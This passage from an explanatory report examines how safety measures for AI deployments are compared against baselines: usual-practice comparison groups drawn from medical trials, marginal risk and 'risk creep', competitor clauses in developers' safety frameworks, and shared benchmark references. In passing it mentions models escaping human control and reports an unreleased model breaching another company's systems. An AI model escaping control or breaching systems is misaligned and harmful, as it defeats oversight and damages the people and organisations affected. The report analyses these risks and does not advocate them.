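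The point about scales is a good answer to anyone who simply compares 12 with 10. But the network's reply also gives the volumes that doctors had chosen for the trial's patients before they enrolled, on the same predicted-weight scale. Most were between 6 and 14 ml/kg, and about half were below 10. So roughly half or more of the patients in the 12 ml/kg group were assigned larger breaths than their doctors had chosen. The trial is strong evidence that 6 is better than 12, but weaker evidence that a hospital using 9 would save nearly nine lives per hundred patients by switching to 6, because that estimate relies on the investigators' judgement about the curve.

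Dawson, Zarin and colleagues (2009) report in *Considering Usual Medical Care in Clinical Trial Design* that the controversy drew in the NIH, the regulator and critical-care researchers, and led to two expert reviews and a federal meeting on usual-care comparisons in November 2005. Thompson, who had presented the network's lessons at that meeting, later concluded with Schoenfeld that researchers can safely compare two treatments within the range of usual care if both count as prudent, good care. They recommend considering a usual-care group when the new treatment lies well outside current practice, or when the research question is whether a strategy beats usual care. Critics of such designs included Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. It argued that both strategies in a sepsis trial departed substantially from usual care, and that without a usual-care group nobody could monitor the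 patients' safety properly or draw firm conclusions afterwards.

A filter vendor could repeat the problem by testing a strict threshold against a lax one when most operators use something in between. The strict threshold might well perform better, but an operator with a middle setting would still not know what it would gain by switching.

### Leaving sites alone or fixing the comparison

The argument for unrestricted usual practice has a few steps:

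1. The study is meant to help operators decide whether to adopt the measure.
2. They would add it to the protections they already have, and those differ.
3. Any set of protections that researchers write down will differ from what many sites have.
4. Therefore only a study that leaves sites alone estimates what operators would gain by adopting the measure.

Giraudeau, Caille and colleagues (2022) defend roughly this position for medicine in *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*. They build on a 1967 distinction between explanatory trials, which aim to understand a treatment, and pragmatic trials, which aim to inform a decision. They argue that researchers running a pragmatic trial should disturb normal care as little as possible and should welcome variation between sites, because that variation mimics the conditions in which people will use the treatment.

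The first step is a choice of purpose, so the argument doesn't apply to a developer who wants to know why its filter works. The third step fails where practice is already uniform, because a written version could then match it. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the sites in the study resemble the deployments that will use the result. Giraudeau and colleagues recommend recruiting typical centres over convenient ones for this reason. They cite a trial of training doctors to identify victims of domestic violence, in which researchers grouped general practices by their characteristics and invited them in random order. AI operators that volunteer for a safety study probably have better protections than those that don't, so leaving the volunteers' practices unchanged would reproduce the usual practice of careful operators.

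People who favour a defined comparison argue that readers need to know what the measure was compared with. If the comparison group received a dozen different things, its average result describes none of them. Variation also adds noise, and some sites may already have something close to the new measure, which hides its effect. *The evolution of mean arterial pressure in critically ill patients on vasopressors* explains that fixing the comparison makes an effect easier to detect, but that both groups may then receive something worse than usual care, or usual practice may change during the trial and leave the control group with outdated care.

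Dawson and colleagues describe two trials that show the drawbacks a defined or a flexible comparison can have. In an ovarian cancer trial, British investigators wanted flexibility in the comparison group because they considered older drug regimens equivalent to a newer one. The Americans insisted on the newer regimen, and the trial used it for everybody. The result was easy to interpret, but doctors who still used the older regimens had to assume that it applied to them too. SPORT, a trial of surgery for back pain, let the non-surgical patients choose from a long list of treatments, which the researchers recorded. So many patients then switched between surgery and the alternatives that the trial supported no clear conclusion about which was better. Patients could also switch under a defined comparison, so SPORT is only partial evidence against flexibility.

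A compromise between the two positions is possible. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, recommend allowing variation where the research question demands it, reducing or monitoring it elsewhere, and justifying anything the study standardises. For a filter study, this could mean leaving each site's protections alone, because they are part of an operator's question. The study could still use the same requests and the same judge of harmfulness everywhere to avoid irrelevant differences between judges.

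### A standard package in three deployments

Suppose a study gives Deployments A, B and C the same standard package of protections, which lets through 60 harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests in each deployment. Adding the new filter cuts this to 15. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own protections | 20 | 80 | 200 |
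| Own protections plus the filter | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard package | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard package plus the filter | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reduction with own protections in both conditions | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| Reduction with the package in both conditions | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Reduction with the package in the comparison condition only | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The package makes A worse and C much better. With the package in both conditions, the filter prevents 45 harmful responses per 1,000 at every site. That figure is correct for an operator that runs the package, but none of these three does. It is more than four times what A would gain today and less than a third of what C would gain. It would be the right figure if a regulator were about to require the package everywhere.

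The last row shows an easy mistake to make. The researchers impose the package on the comparison group but let the filter group keep its own protections. Deployment A then appears to gain most from the filter and C least, when the opposite is true for operators. This happens because A's own protections are better than the package and C's are worse, and the comparison counts those differences as effects of the filter. Freedland and colleagues warn that changing only the control group's care confounds a trial. They cite a heart-failure trial that avoided the problem by giving both groups the same extra education.

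A third option is to use the package as a minimum. Deployment A keeps its own protections, while B and C upgrade to the package in both conditions. The reductions are then 10, 45 and 45. This is a form of enhanced usual practice, and it doesn't weaken the protections at any site. It still understates what C would gain by adding the filter to its present system, but C's operator might reasonably install basic protections first and would then want to know how much the filter adds to them.

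### What should shape the choice

Turner and colleagues reviewed what researchers had written about deciding the content of a usual-care group. They searched four databases up to January 2022, asked experts for further material, and screened 1,611 titles and abstracts. They included 16 articles, 15 from the United States and one from Canada, and sorted the advice into factors related to a trial's setting and to what the trial has to achieve.

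The setting includes the trial's aim, existing practice, any clinical guidelines, and the size and vulnerability of the group under study. If existing care is highly variable or falls below a recognised standard, the literature supports defining or improving it. A small population is another reason to do so, since researchers who cannot recruit more people need to reduce noise. Vulnerability can be a reason for or against it. In a suicide-prevention trial it was a reason to improve usual care, while several authors in critical care argued that a fixed protocol could deny very sick patients the treatment they needed. Two of the critical care articles describe three trials in which misjudging usual care had serious or fatal consequences for patients in the control group.

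The second set of factors is the researchers' obligations to others. The trial must protect participants, produce knowledge that can improve practice, be scientifically sound, avoid waste, and be feasible and acceptable to the people who take part. These demands conflict. For example, improving the control group's care protects its members but makes the result less relevant to places where care stays the same. Turner and colleagues recommend looking at the setting first, because it determines which demands should take priority.

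They then describe the work in three stages:

- Gather information by documenting current practice, including practice at the participating institutions, checking whether participants can actually get that care, and reading the guidelines.
- Decide by asking how far practice varies between sites, how much it overlaps with the new treatment, whether it meets accepted standards, and which comparison policymakers and providers would find meaningful.
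- Record the decision and the reasons for it, then monitor what the usual-care group receives during the trial.

This review is an organised summary of opinion. Only one of its 16 articles was an empirical study, and the reviewers decided which passages counted as factors or steps. They acknowledge that the review gives no insight into how designing a comparison works in practice. It excludes drug trials, which probably makes it more relevant to AI safety measures, since adding a filter or a review team is more like reorganising a clinic than prescribing a pill.

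Most of the factors apply to AI with little change. A companion app for teenagers has more vulnerable users than a programmer's command line, and a study with six operators has a small population even if each operator handles many conversations. One of the reviewed articles adds that usual care is especially hard to define when practice varies for several reasons at once, such as patients' needs, available resources and clinicians' preferences. An evaluator should also ask why practice varies between deployments. If a medical chatbot answers questions about drug doses because its users are nurses, a standard filter that blocks those answers would make the chatbot in the comparison condition less useful for its intended purpose. But if two similar shops have different filters only because they bought them in different years, using a common setting for both would lose little.

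### Whether a study may leave a site poorly protected

In live deployments, a weak comparison condition can expose users to harm. Many tests largely avoid this ethical problem because researchers replay stored requests and only the graders read the answers.

According to the medical articles in Turner and colleagues' review, if a clinic currently offers no treatment, an untreated control group is acceptable when no guideline exists, but not when guidelines show that other places offer something better. Researchers also may not withhold care that patients already receive. Under that last rule, it would be wrong to give Deployment A the standard package. If its comparison group handled 5,000 risky requests, the study would cause about 200 additional harmful responses.

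Leaving Deployment C as it is takes nothing away from its users, and medicine has accepted a control group on similar grounds. The ESPRIT trial tested an anti-clotting drug during procedures to open blocked heart arteries. A similar drug had already shown benefits, and the FDA challenged the plan to give the control group a placebo. A survey of investigators at 49 of the trial's sites then showed that only 30% used drugs of this class, and many of those only as a rescue. Dawson and colleagues recount that the FDA and the investigators accepted the placebo because patients would not lose a treatment they would otherwise have had, even though both thought usual care might fall short of best practice.

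That reasoning treats the researchers as bystanders to bad practice, but the study itself may give them a duty to act. In the suicide-prevention trial, screening revealed people's depression to the researchers, which gave them a duty to watch over the control group as well. Researchers who log conversations in Deployment C will similarly find particular users in danger. Acting on what they find turns unrestricted usual practice into enhanced usual practice, so they should plan for this and respond the same way in both groups.

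Unequal monitoring can also bias the results. A large trial of blood-pressure treatment followed one group more closely than the other. Its researchers could not fairly compare events that staff diagnosed by observation, such as non-fatal heart attacks, so they used deaths from any cause as their only primary outcome. In an AI study where only one group has human reviewers, the reviewers might both prevent harmful responses and find more of those that remain.

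Freedland and colleagues set a further condition for comparing a treatment with inadequate care. Besides being expected to do better, the treatment should be designed to narrow the gap between the deprived group and everyone else, and it should be feasible to continue in that group's setting. A vendor would not meet this condition if it tested an expensive filter in Deployment C because the numbers would look impressive, knowing that the operator couldn't afford to keep it.

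Dawson and colleagues add that much depends on whether the harm could be serious or irreversible. This may matter more in AI than in medicine, because a patient in a control group usually bears the risk and has agreed to it, whereas a dangerous answer can injure people who have never used the product. If the answers are insulting or misleading, leaving C as it is for a few weeks may be defensible. If they help with weapons or self-harm, it is better to give both groups a minimum level of protection, even though the test would then measure a reduction of 45 when the filter's real gain at C would be 160.

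### Finding out what usual practice is

Both kinds of comparison depend on knowing what sites currently do. A defined comparison meant to represent usual practice has to be modelled on it, and an unrestricted one can't be interpreted without a record of what sites did. The most direct way to find out is to ask, as the ESPRIT investigators did. The answer they got was close to the national figures, which showed that the earlier drug was not used in 65–75% of procedures. But what people report can differ from what they do. The large questionnaire in the ventilation dispute recorded the settings that specialists said they would start with, and the network had to check patient records to see whether doctors later changed them. In one county, 131 patients still had high airway pressures on the first day and were on a ventilator two days later. Their volumes had fallen by an average of only 30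 ml.

For an AI deployment, a survey would ask which protections the operator has installed and who reviews flagged conversations. Researchers can check the answers against configuration records, which show the model version, the system prompt, the filter's threshold and whether it screens requests, responses or both. But these records show what the operator intended, which may differ from how the system behaved. A setting that read "on" would not have revealed the software error that leaked parts of flagged answers during Anthropic's 2025 red teaming.

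Logs come closer to what users experienced, but gaps in them are hard to interpret. In the same county, records included the airway pressure for only 68% of patients, and the ARDS Network took this as a sign that many doctors were unconcerned about it. Some doctors may have just failed to write it down. If a deployment's logs contain no human reviews, the operator may have no reviewers or may keep their work in another system. Similarly, a low count of blocked answers could mean a weak filter or harmless traffic. Testers can resolve much of this ambiguity by sending the same set of risky requests through each site's real product, which would produce figures like the 20, 80 and 200 in the example.

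Freedland and colleagues suggest turning treatment guidelines into checklists for assessing the care both groups receive, using only items supported by strong evidence. An AI version would have few items at first, but it would let researchers describe sites in the same terms. The items would have to be specific, because "has a content filter" could describe anything from a list of banned words to a trained classifier.

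Public sources take less work to use but are less complete. The AI Agent Index, for example, compiles public information about agents' design and safety features, and developers' system cards describe some protections in detail. These sources cover only what has been disclosed, and a developer may have a protection that it never mentions, or mention one that a particular product lacks.

The evidence that protections differ is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from differences in how systems behave, such as differences in refusals between GPT-4o and its rivals or in safety advice between apps and APIs. These results compare developers or interfaces, so they don't show which protections a bank or a shop has added to, or switched off in, the model it rents. Researchers comparing operators have to collect that information themselves.

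British mental health research shows the harm that neglecting the comparison can do. Early trials found that an intensive outreach programme for people with severe mental illness did better than "treatment as usual", and the government invested heavily in it. Later studies found that the programme kept no more people out of hospital than the existing community teams did. Freedland and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Tom Burns, who argued that researchers might have learned this years sooner if they had treated the community teams as a rival treatment and described their work as carefully as the new programme's.

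## Other systems as the baseline

A comparison with usual practice takes what one deployment already has as its baseline. When developers decide how strongly to protect a new model, they often compare it with other AI systems and ask how much danger it adds, which is its marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total amount.

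Some industries set absolute limits on risk, which don't depend on how safe other systems are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers can't easily copy this approach because, as Williams and colleagues point out, AI catastrophes would be rare, would depend heavily on context and have left little data. It is easier to compare two systems than to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

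Marginal risk is the harm with the new system minus the harm at the baseline, whereas the effect of a safety measure is the harm without the measure minus the harm with it. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't change a filter's effect, but it can change whether the developer thinks a filter is needed.

### One filter against five baselines

In this invented example, a developer has built an assistant and must decide whether to add a filter. Each figure is the harm expected in a year from one kind of misuse if the named system were the only AI available to attackers. The new assistant's figure is 30 without the filter and 14 with it. The developer will accept an increase of up to 5 over its baseline.

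| Baseline | Harm at the baseline | Marginal risk without the filter | Marginal risk with the filter | Is the filter needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | +20 | +4 | Yes |
| Best models of a fixed past year | 12 | +18 | +2 | Yes |
| Developer's own earlier model | 17 | +13 | −3 | Yes |
| Shared reference system | 22 | +8 | −8 | Yes |
| Competitor's model | 27 | +3 | −13 | No |

The filter prevents 16 units of harm whichever baseline the developer picks. But the competitor's model is so dangerous that, compared with it, the assistant adds only 3 units of harm even without the filter, so the developer can leave the filter out without breaking its own rule.

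*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets the no-AI baseline by estimating the risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates what the models add. This works for cyberattacks, which were common before chatbots existed, but much less well for loss of control over an AI system, which has no earlier rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

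For an ordinary product, the no-AI baseline is often the process that the AI replaces. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that an organisation should compare a new AI system with this process before deploying it. They note that the correct answers needed to score both are often missing, particularly for long-established processes that everyone assumes are safe. For example, a bank replacing its help-desk staff with a chatbot may never have counted how often the staff gave harmful advice.

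A baseline set in a fixed past year does not change as models improve. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a rival's model that already replaced the specialist could keep every later model below the threshold.

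A developer's own earlier model is convenient because the developer knows it well, but the comparison hides any risk that the earlier model already posed. A competitor's model is harder to use as a baseline because the developer neither controls it nor knows it well.

### Before and after AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the table, the first two rows are pre-AI and the competitor's model is post-AI. The developer's earlier model doesn't clearly fit either type, because someone else may already offer a more dangerous one.

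Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already raised the problem of whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own.

There is a good case for using the post-AI baseline to judge a single release. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, the release may change little, and a comparison with 2023 would include harm that would happen anyway. The pre-AI baseline also becomes less realistic each year, as do trials whose control group may use only the internet. However, the post-AI baseline leaves nobody responsible for the total risk from all releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other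 available models can be valuable, but warns that with so many releases a year this could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

Suppose again that harm without AI is 10, and that several developers release systems in turn, each allowed to cause up to 5 more harm than the most dangerous system already available.

| Release | Harm with the most dangerous available system | Increase on the previous release | Increase on no AI |
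|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 20 |

Harm triples even though every release passes. The second release would have failed if the developers had compared it with having no AI. The five releases could come from five companies within a year, each truthfully reporting a small marginal risk. A company whose next model would add 8 could also pass by releasing it in two steps of 4. A percentage limit is worse in the long run because the permitted increase grows with each release. With increases of 10% per release, harm goes from 10 to about 26 after ten releases, and the last release adds more than twice as much as the first.

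Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice its water heating up, and report that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues list it among the field's open problems, asking how to measure risk so that results remain comparable and still show accumulation across the industry. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, become more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. To follow that last recommendation, someone must decide how much total risk is unacceptable, which can't be determined from marginal risk alone.

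The problem is harder for developers that let anyone download their models, because they cannot withdraw a release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, propose that developers compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, and set the level of scrutiny accordingly. A model beyond the frontier of closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it would get simplified evaluation. They also warn that small increases across successive releases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change. Such a review would be essential under their scheme because, if the closed frontier moves quickly, a model that needed an audit last year could qualify for simplified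 evaluation this year with the same dangerous abilities.

### "Globally at least as good"

Measuring a new system against existing ones doesn't have to make things worse over time. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues explain that under this principle nobody may introduce a system less safe than the current state of the art. In the series above, this rule would permit no increase, so the harm figure would stay at 10. When engineers build something safer, the standard for the next system rises.

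The rule would need some care in AI because a new model often joins the models already in use, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. Total harm can therefore rise even if no model is more dangerous than the last. GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art, but an AI developer seeking permission to weaken its safeguards will compare itself with a badly protected rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

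### Competitor clauses

Several AI developers have nevertheless written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the protections they will apply. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, in the versions they reviewed, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

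| Company and date | How other systems enter the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may change the recommended security level if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
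| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers the capability a model adds to available tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

The six differ considerably. Only Anthropic and OpenAI set out a procedure for responding to a less careful rival. Amazon doesn't mention other AI models in its thresholds, although "existing tools" could include them. Read literally, Meta's wording has the odd consequence that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still happen using the other.

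Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, and the competitor clause was an exception to that commitment. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, and the latest revision took effect in July. The new policy drops the commitment, so the exception is no longer necessary. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

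In exchange, Anthropic has accepted more reporting duties. It publishes regular Risk Reports, which must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it concludes that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. In that case it must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the report needs approval from management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as assessing both overall and marginal risk. Publishing both makes it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small marginal one.

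Under the current policy, comparison with competitors can also require Anthropic to do more. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant rivals can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safety measure where the burden would be no greater than it was for the rival, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

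OpenAI's clause is in the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, it promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached another company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 wording may therefore not last.

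### The argument for matching a weaker rival

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the six companies that justify this use of marginal risk in any detail. Their reasoning, with the commercial motive that Williams and colleagues suspect lies behind it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A rival offers a system with the same dangerous capabilities.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Anyone whom this company's safeguards stop can get the same help from the rival.
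4. So the company's stricter safeguards hardly reduce total harm.
5. Strict safeguards cost money and time, and may cost customers.
6. So the company may lower its safeguards to something nearer the rival's.

The company has to verify the first two premises and then show that total risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues treat these as three separate steps and find that the frameworks don't explain how companies would carry out any of them.

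Even a developer's own model can be hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined for certain whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on published claims that exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside because developers keep some of them secret, and different techniques can give equal protection. Direct tests may not settle the matter either, since Bowen and colleagues' 39 dangerous requests clearly distinguished only one of four models. Competitive pressure also pushes a company to overrate its rival's capabilities or underrate its rival's safeguards, because either error gives it permission to weaken its own safeguards.

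OpenAI's promise of rigorous confirmation answers this objection in principle. Companies have already done joint testing, which could make such confirmation feasible. A company could also decline to use the clause whenever it lacked the evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of its own competitor commitments applies, and will then have to use its best judgement.

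Williams and colleagues doubt premise 3, which is about attackers. An attacker may not know that the rival's model can help, or may find it difficult to use, especially if it has to be downloaded and run on expensive hardware. If the company then weakens the safeguards on its own well-known product, this attacker gains something new. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths and do more than either would allow alone. These reasons don't show that most attackers would fail to switch, and the brief itself rates switching costs as probably low in most cases, but premise 4 requires nearly all attackers to switch.

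The premise does not hold for harm that nobody seeks out. Someone who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't go looking for the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and causes 20 serious incidents per million a year, while a more careful company has 50 million users and causes 2 per million. Together they cause 300 incidents. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1,200, although neither product is now worse than the other. Even if it stays slightly safer than the rival, at 19 per million, the total is 1,150. OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective" therefore achieves little by itself, and limiting the total harm depends mostly on its separate condition on overall risk. The clauses concern severe or catastrophic harm, so they don't authorise a company to accept more bad medical advice, but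 an operator who applied the same reasoning to an everyday filter would make this mistake.

Risks from the models themselves can also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the risks were independent, a second such model would roughly double the chance that at least one escapes. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

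The argument also assumes that lowering one company's safeguards won't affect what the others do. A rule that lets each company match a weaker rival allows the least careful developer to set the standard for all. If the others all followed OpenAI's rule, none would be less careful than that developer, but all could end up only slightly more careful, and a still less careful newcomer would start the process again. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an even less stable version, in which companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

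Anthropic replies that acting alone can also make the world less safe. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause but a weaker one for removing a particular filter, since a developer can often keep a filter and still compete, as Anthropic plans to do with its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. The company also defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and much depends on that word. If developers could agree on common safeguards, those risks would be avoidable, which may be why the policy calls for evidence of lobbying.

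A company might be responsible for its share of harm even if the total stayed the same. Williams and colleagues use the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, even though each could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. The brief doesn't offer a full legal analysis for AI, but the case shows that even if a company's safeguards would not have prevented a harm, it does not follow that the company may remove them.

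### A shared reference

Some of these problems arise because each company picks its own comparison. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses the same comparison for every company. It grades a system by comparing how often its responses break the benchmark's rules with how often a reference system's do. A buyer can then compare two products even if their developers have never tested each other's models.

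Like any published score, the grade describes a whole system rather than the filter inside it. If the reference system gives 40 violating responses per 1,000 prompts, and the three deployments from the earlier example have the same rates on the benchmark as before, the new filter would take Deployment A from 0.5 to 0.25 times the reference rate, B from 2 to 0.5 times, and C from 5 times to 1. The difference between A's 0.25 and C's 1 mostly reflects the other safeguards A has installed.

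Any error in the reference rate also affects every grade. If the rate of 40 violations per 1,000 was estimated from 1,000 separate prompts, its 95% confidence interval is about 28 to 52. Deployment C's multiple of 1 could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4, even ignoring the uncertainty in C's own rate. More prompts would narrow this range.

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark instead measures how much safety a system loses under attack, in effect comparing each system with itself. This isolates the attack's effect, but an unsafe system can still show a small loss. If one system goes from 20 violations per 1,000 to 120 under attack, and another goes from 150 to 200, the second loses half as much safety but has more violations both before and during the attack. Buyers therefore need both rates as well as the difference.

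The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a different kind of reference, a "safe reference model" whose serious risks are already considered acceptable. A developer that shows its new model to be similarly safe or safer can take on lighter assessment duties. The developer must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, which favours its own earlier models over competitors' models whose details are secret. This is closer to GAMAB than to a competitor clause because the reference must be acceptable in its own right, so a competitor's unsafe model doesn't qualify. Small permitted differences could still accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next, so it would be safer to compare new models regularly with one that has had a full assessment.

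The Code is more permissive about security, meaning protection against theft of a model. According to Williams and colleagues, its sixth commitment appears to allow developers to assess security risks relative to openly downloadable models. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than a free one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the AI Act allows developers to assess safety risks relative to competitors' models.

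### When the reference changes

Every shared reference eventually becomes outdated. Suppose the benchmark's owner replaces the old reference system with a safer one that gives 20 violations per 1,000 prompts, and that a deployment passes if its violation rate is at most one and a half times the reference rate. The three deployments, all with the new filter, don't change.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
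|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 prompts | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Multiple of the old reference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiple of the new reference | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Every multiple doubles, and C goes from a pass to a fail. A customer who saw only the grades might conclude that C's filter had stopped working. If the new reference were more dangerous than the old one, every product would seem to improve, and a developer could remove a safeguard without lowering its product's grade.

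Freezing the reference would avoid this, but as products improved, nearly all of them would get the top grade and buyers could no longer tell them apart. A better solution is to run the old and new references on the same prompts with the same judge, and to publish each product's grade against both for a time, along with its plain violation rate. In this example, doubling the old multiples gives the new ones. If the owner also changed the prompts or the judge, no single conversion would work, and the old products would need retesting. A downloadable model makes a better reference because testers can keep an exact copy, while the developer of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone.

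## What an average effect means when sites differ

A study that tests the new filter in Deployments A, B and C will probably report one average reduction, even though the filter prevents 10 harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests in A and 160 in C. The average is hard to interpret because the three operators had different protections beforehand, may have set up the filter differently, and receive different numbers of risky requests.

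### One name for several treatments

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person as the difference between the outcome the person would have with the treatment and the outcome they would have without it. This definition works only if each outcome has a single value. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) examines what happens when this "no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption" fails. The assumption is part of a broader one that Donald Rubin named the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* divides Rubin's assumption into two conditions. A treatment must affect a person in the same way however they came to receive it, and its effect must not depend on who else receives it. A filter violates the second condition if the attacks it catches in one deployment help train the protections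 of another.

The same label can cover several versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months, others continue, and some add formula. A mother who starts because a programme asked her to may also behave differently from one who chose to. Infant weights can therefore differ between mothers who all count as having started. Similarly, an operator who buys a filter and tunes it for months is running a different version from one who installs it because a regulator insists.

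The comparison condition has versions too. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, which concerns liver transplants, recognizes that donated livers vary in quality but treats never receiving a transplant as a condition that "has only one version". That assumption is convenient, but patients without a transplant still get medical care, which presumably varies between hospitals. For AI systems, a comparison condition of "no protection" comes close to having a single version if testers use models that never refuse, but one of "usual practice" almost never does.

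The two conditions can also become more alike than planned. In TiME, a trial that Giraudeau and colleagues describe, some kidney dialysis centres were supposed to lengthen sessions to at least 255 minutes, while the others continued as usual. The first group prescribed 219 minutes on average and the second 210, largely because patients refused longer sessions or their doctors thought them unnecessary. The trial stopped early. Any difference in deaths would have reflected about nine extra minutes per session, so it would have been weak evidence about the effect of the 255-minute sessions in the protocol.

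The effect of even a carefully standardised treatment depends on its surroundings. In *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies*, Checkley, Hossen and colleagues (2022) discuss a trial in 3,200 households in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda. One group received a gas stove, a continuous supply of fuel and regular encouragement to use them, while the other kept its usual way of cooking. Checkley and colleagues call the treatment effect an "extrinsic property", meaning that it depends partly on the participants and circumstances. For example, a gas stove can remove only the smoke that a household would otherwise have breathed.

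### Stating the quantity before measuring it

Drug regulators have a procedure for making such details explicit. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to international guidance on the statistics of drug trials, asks researchers to define an estimand before they choose a method of analysis. The estimand is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate, and its definition has five parts. The right-hand column extends the guidance beyond medicine by applying these parts to the filter.

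| Part of the estimand | Example for the filter study |
|---|---|
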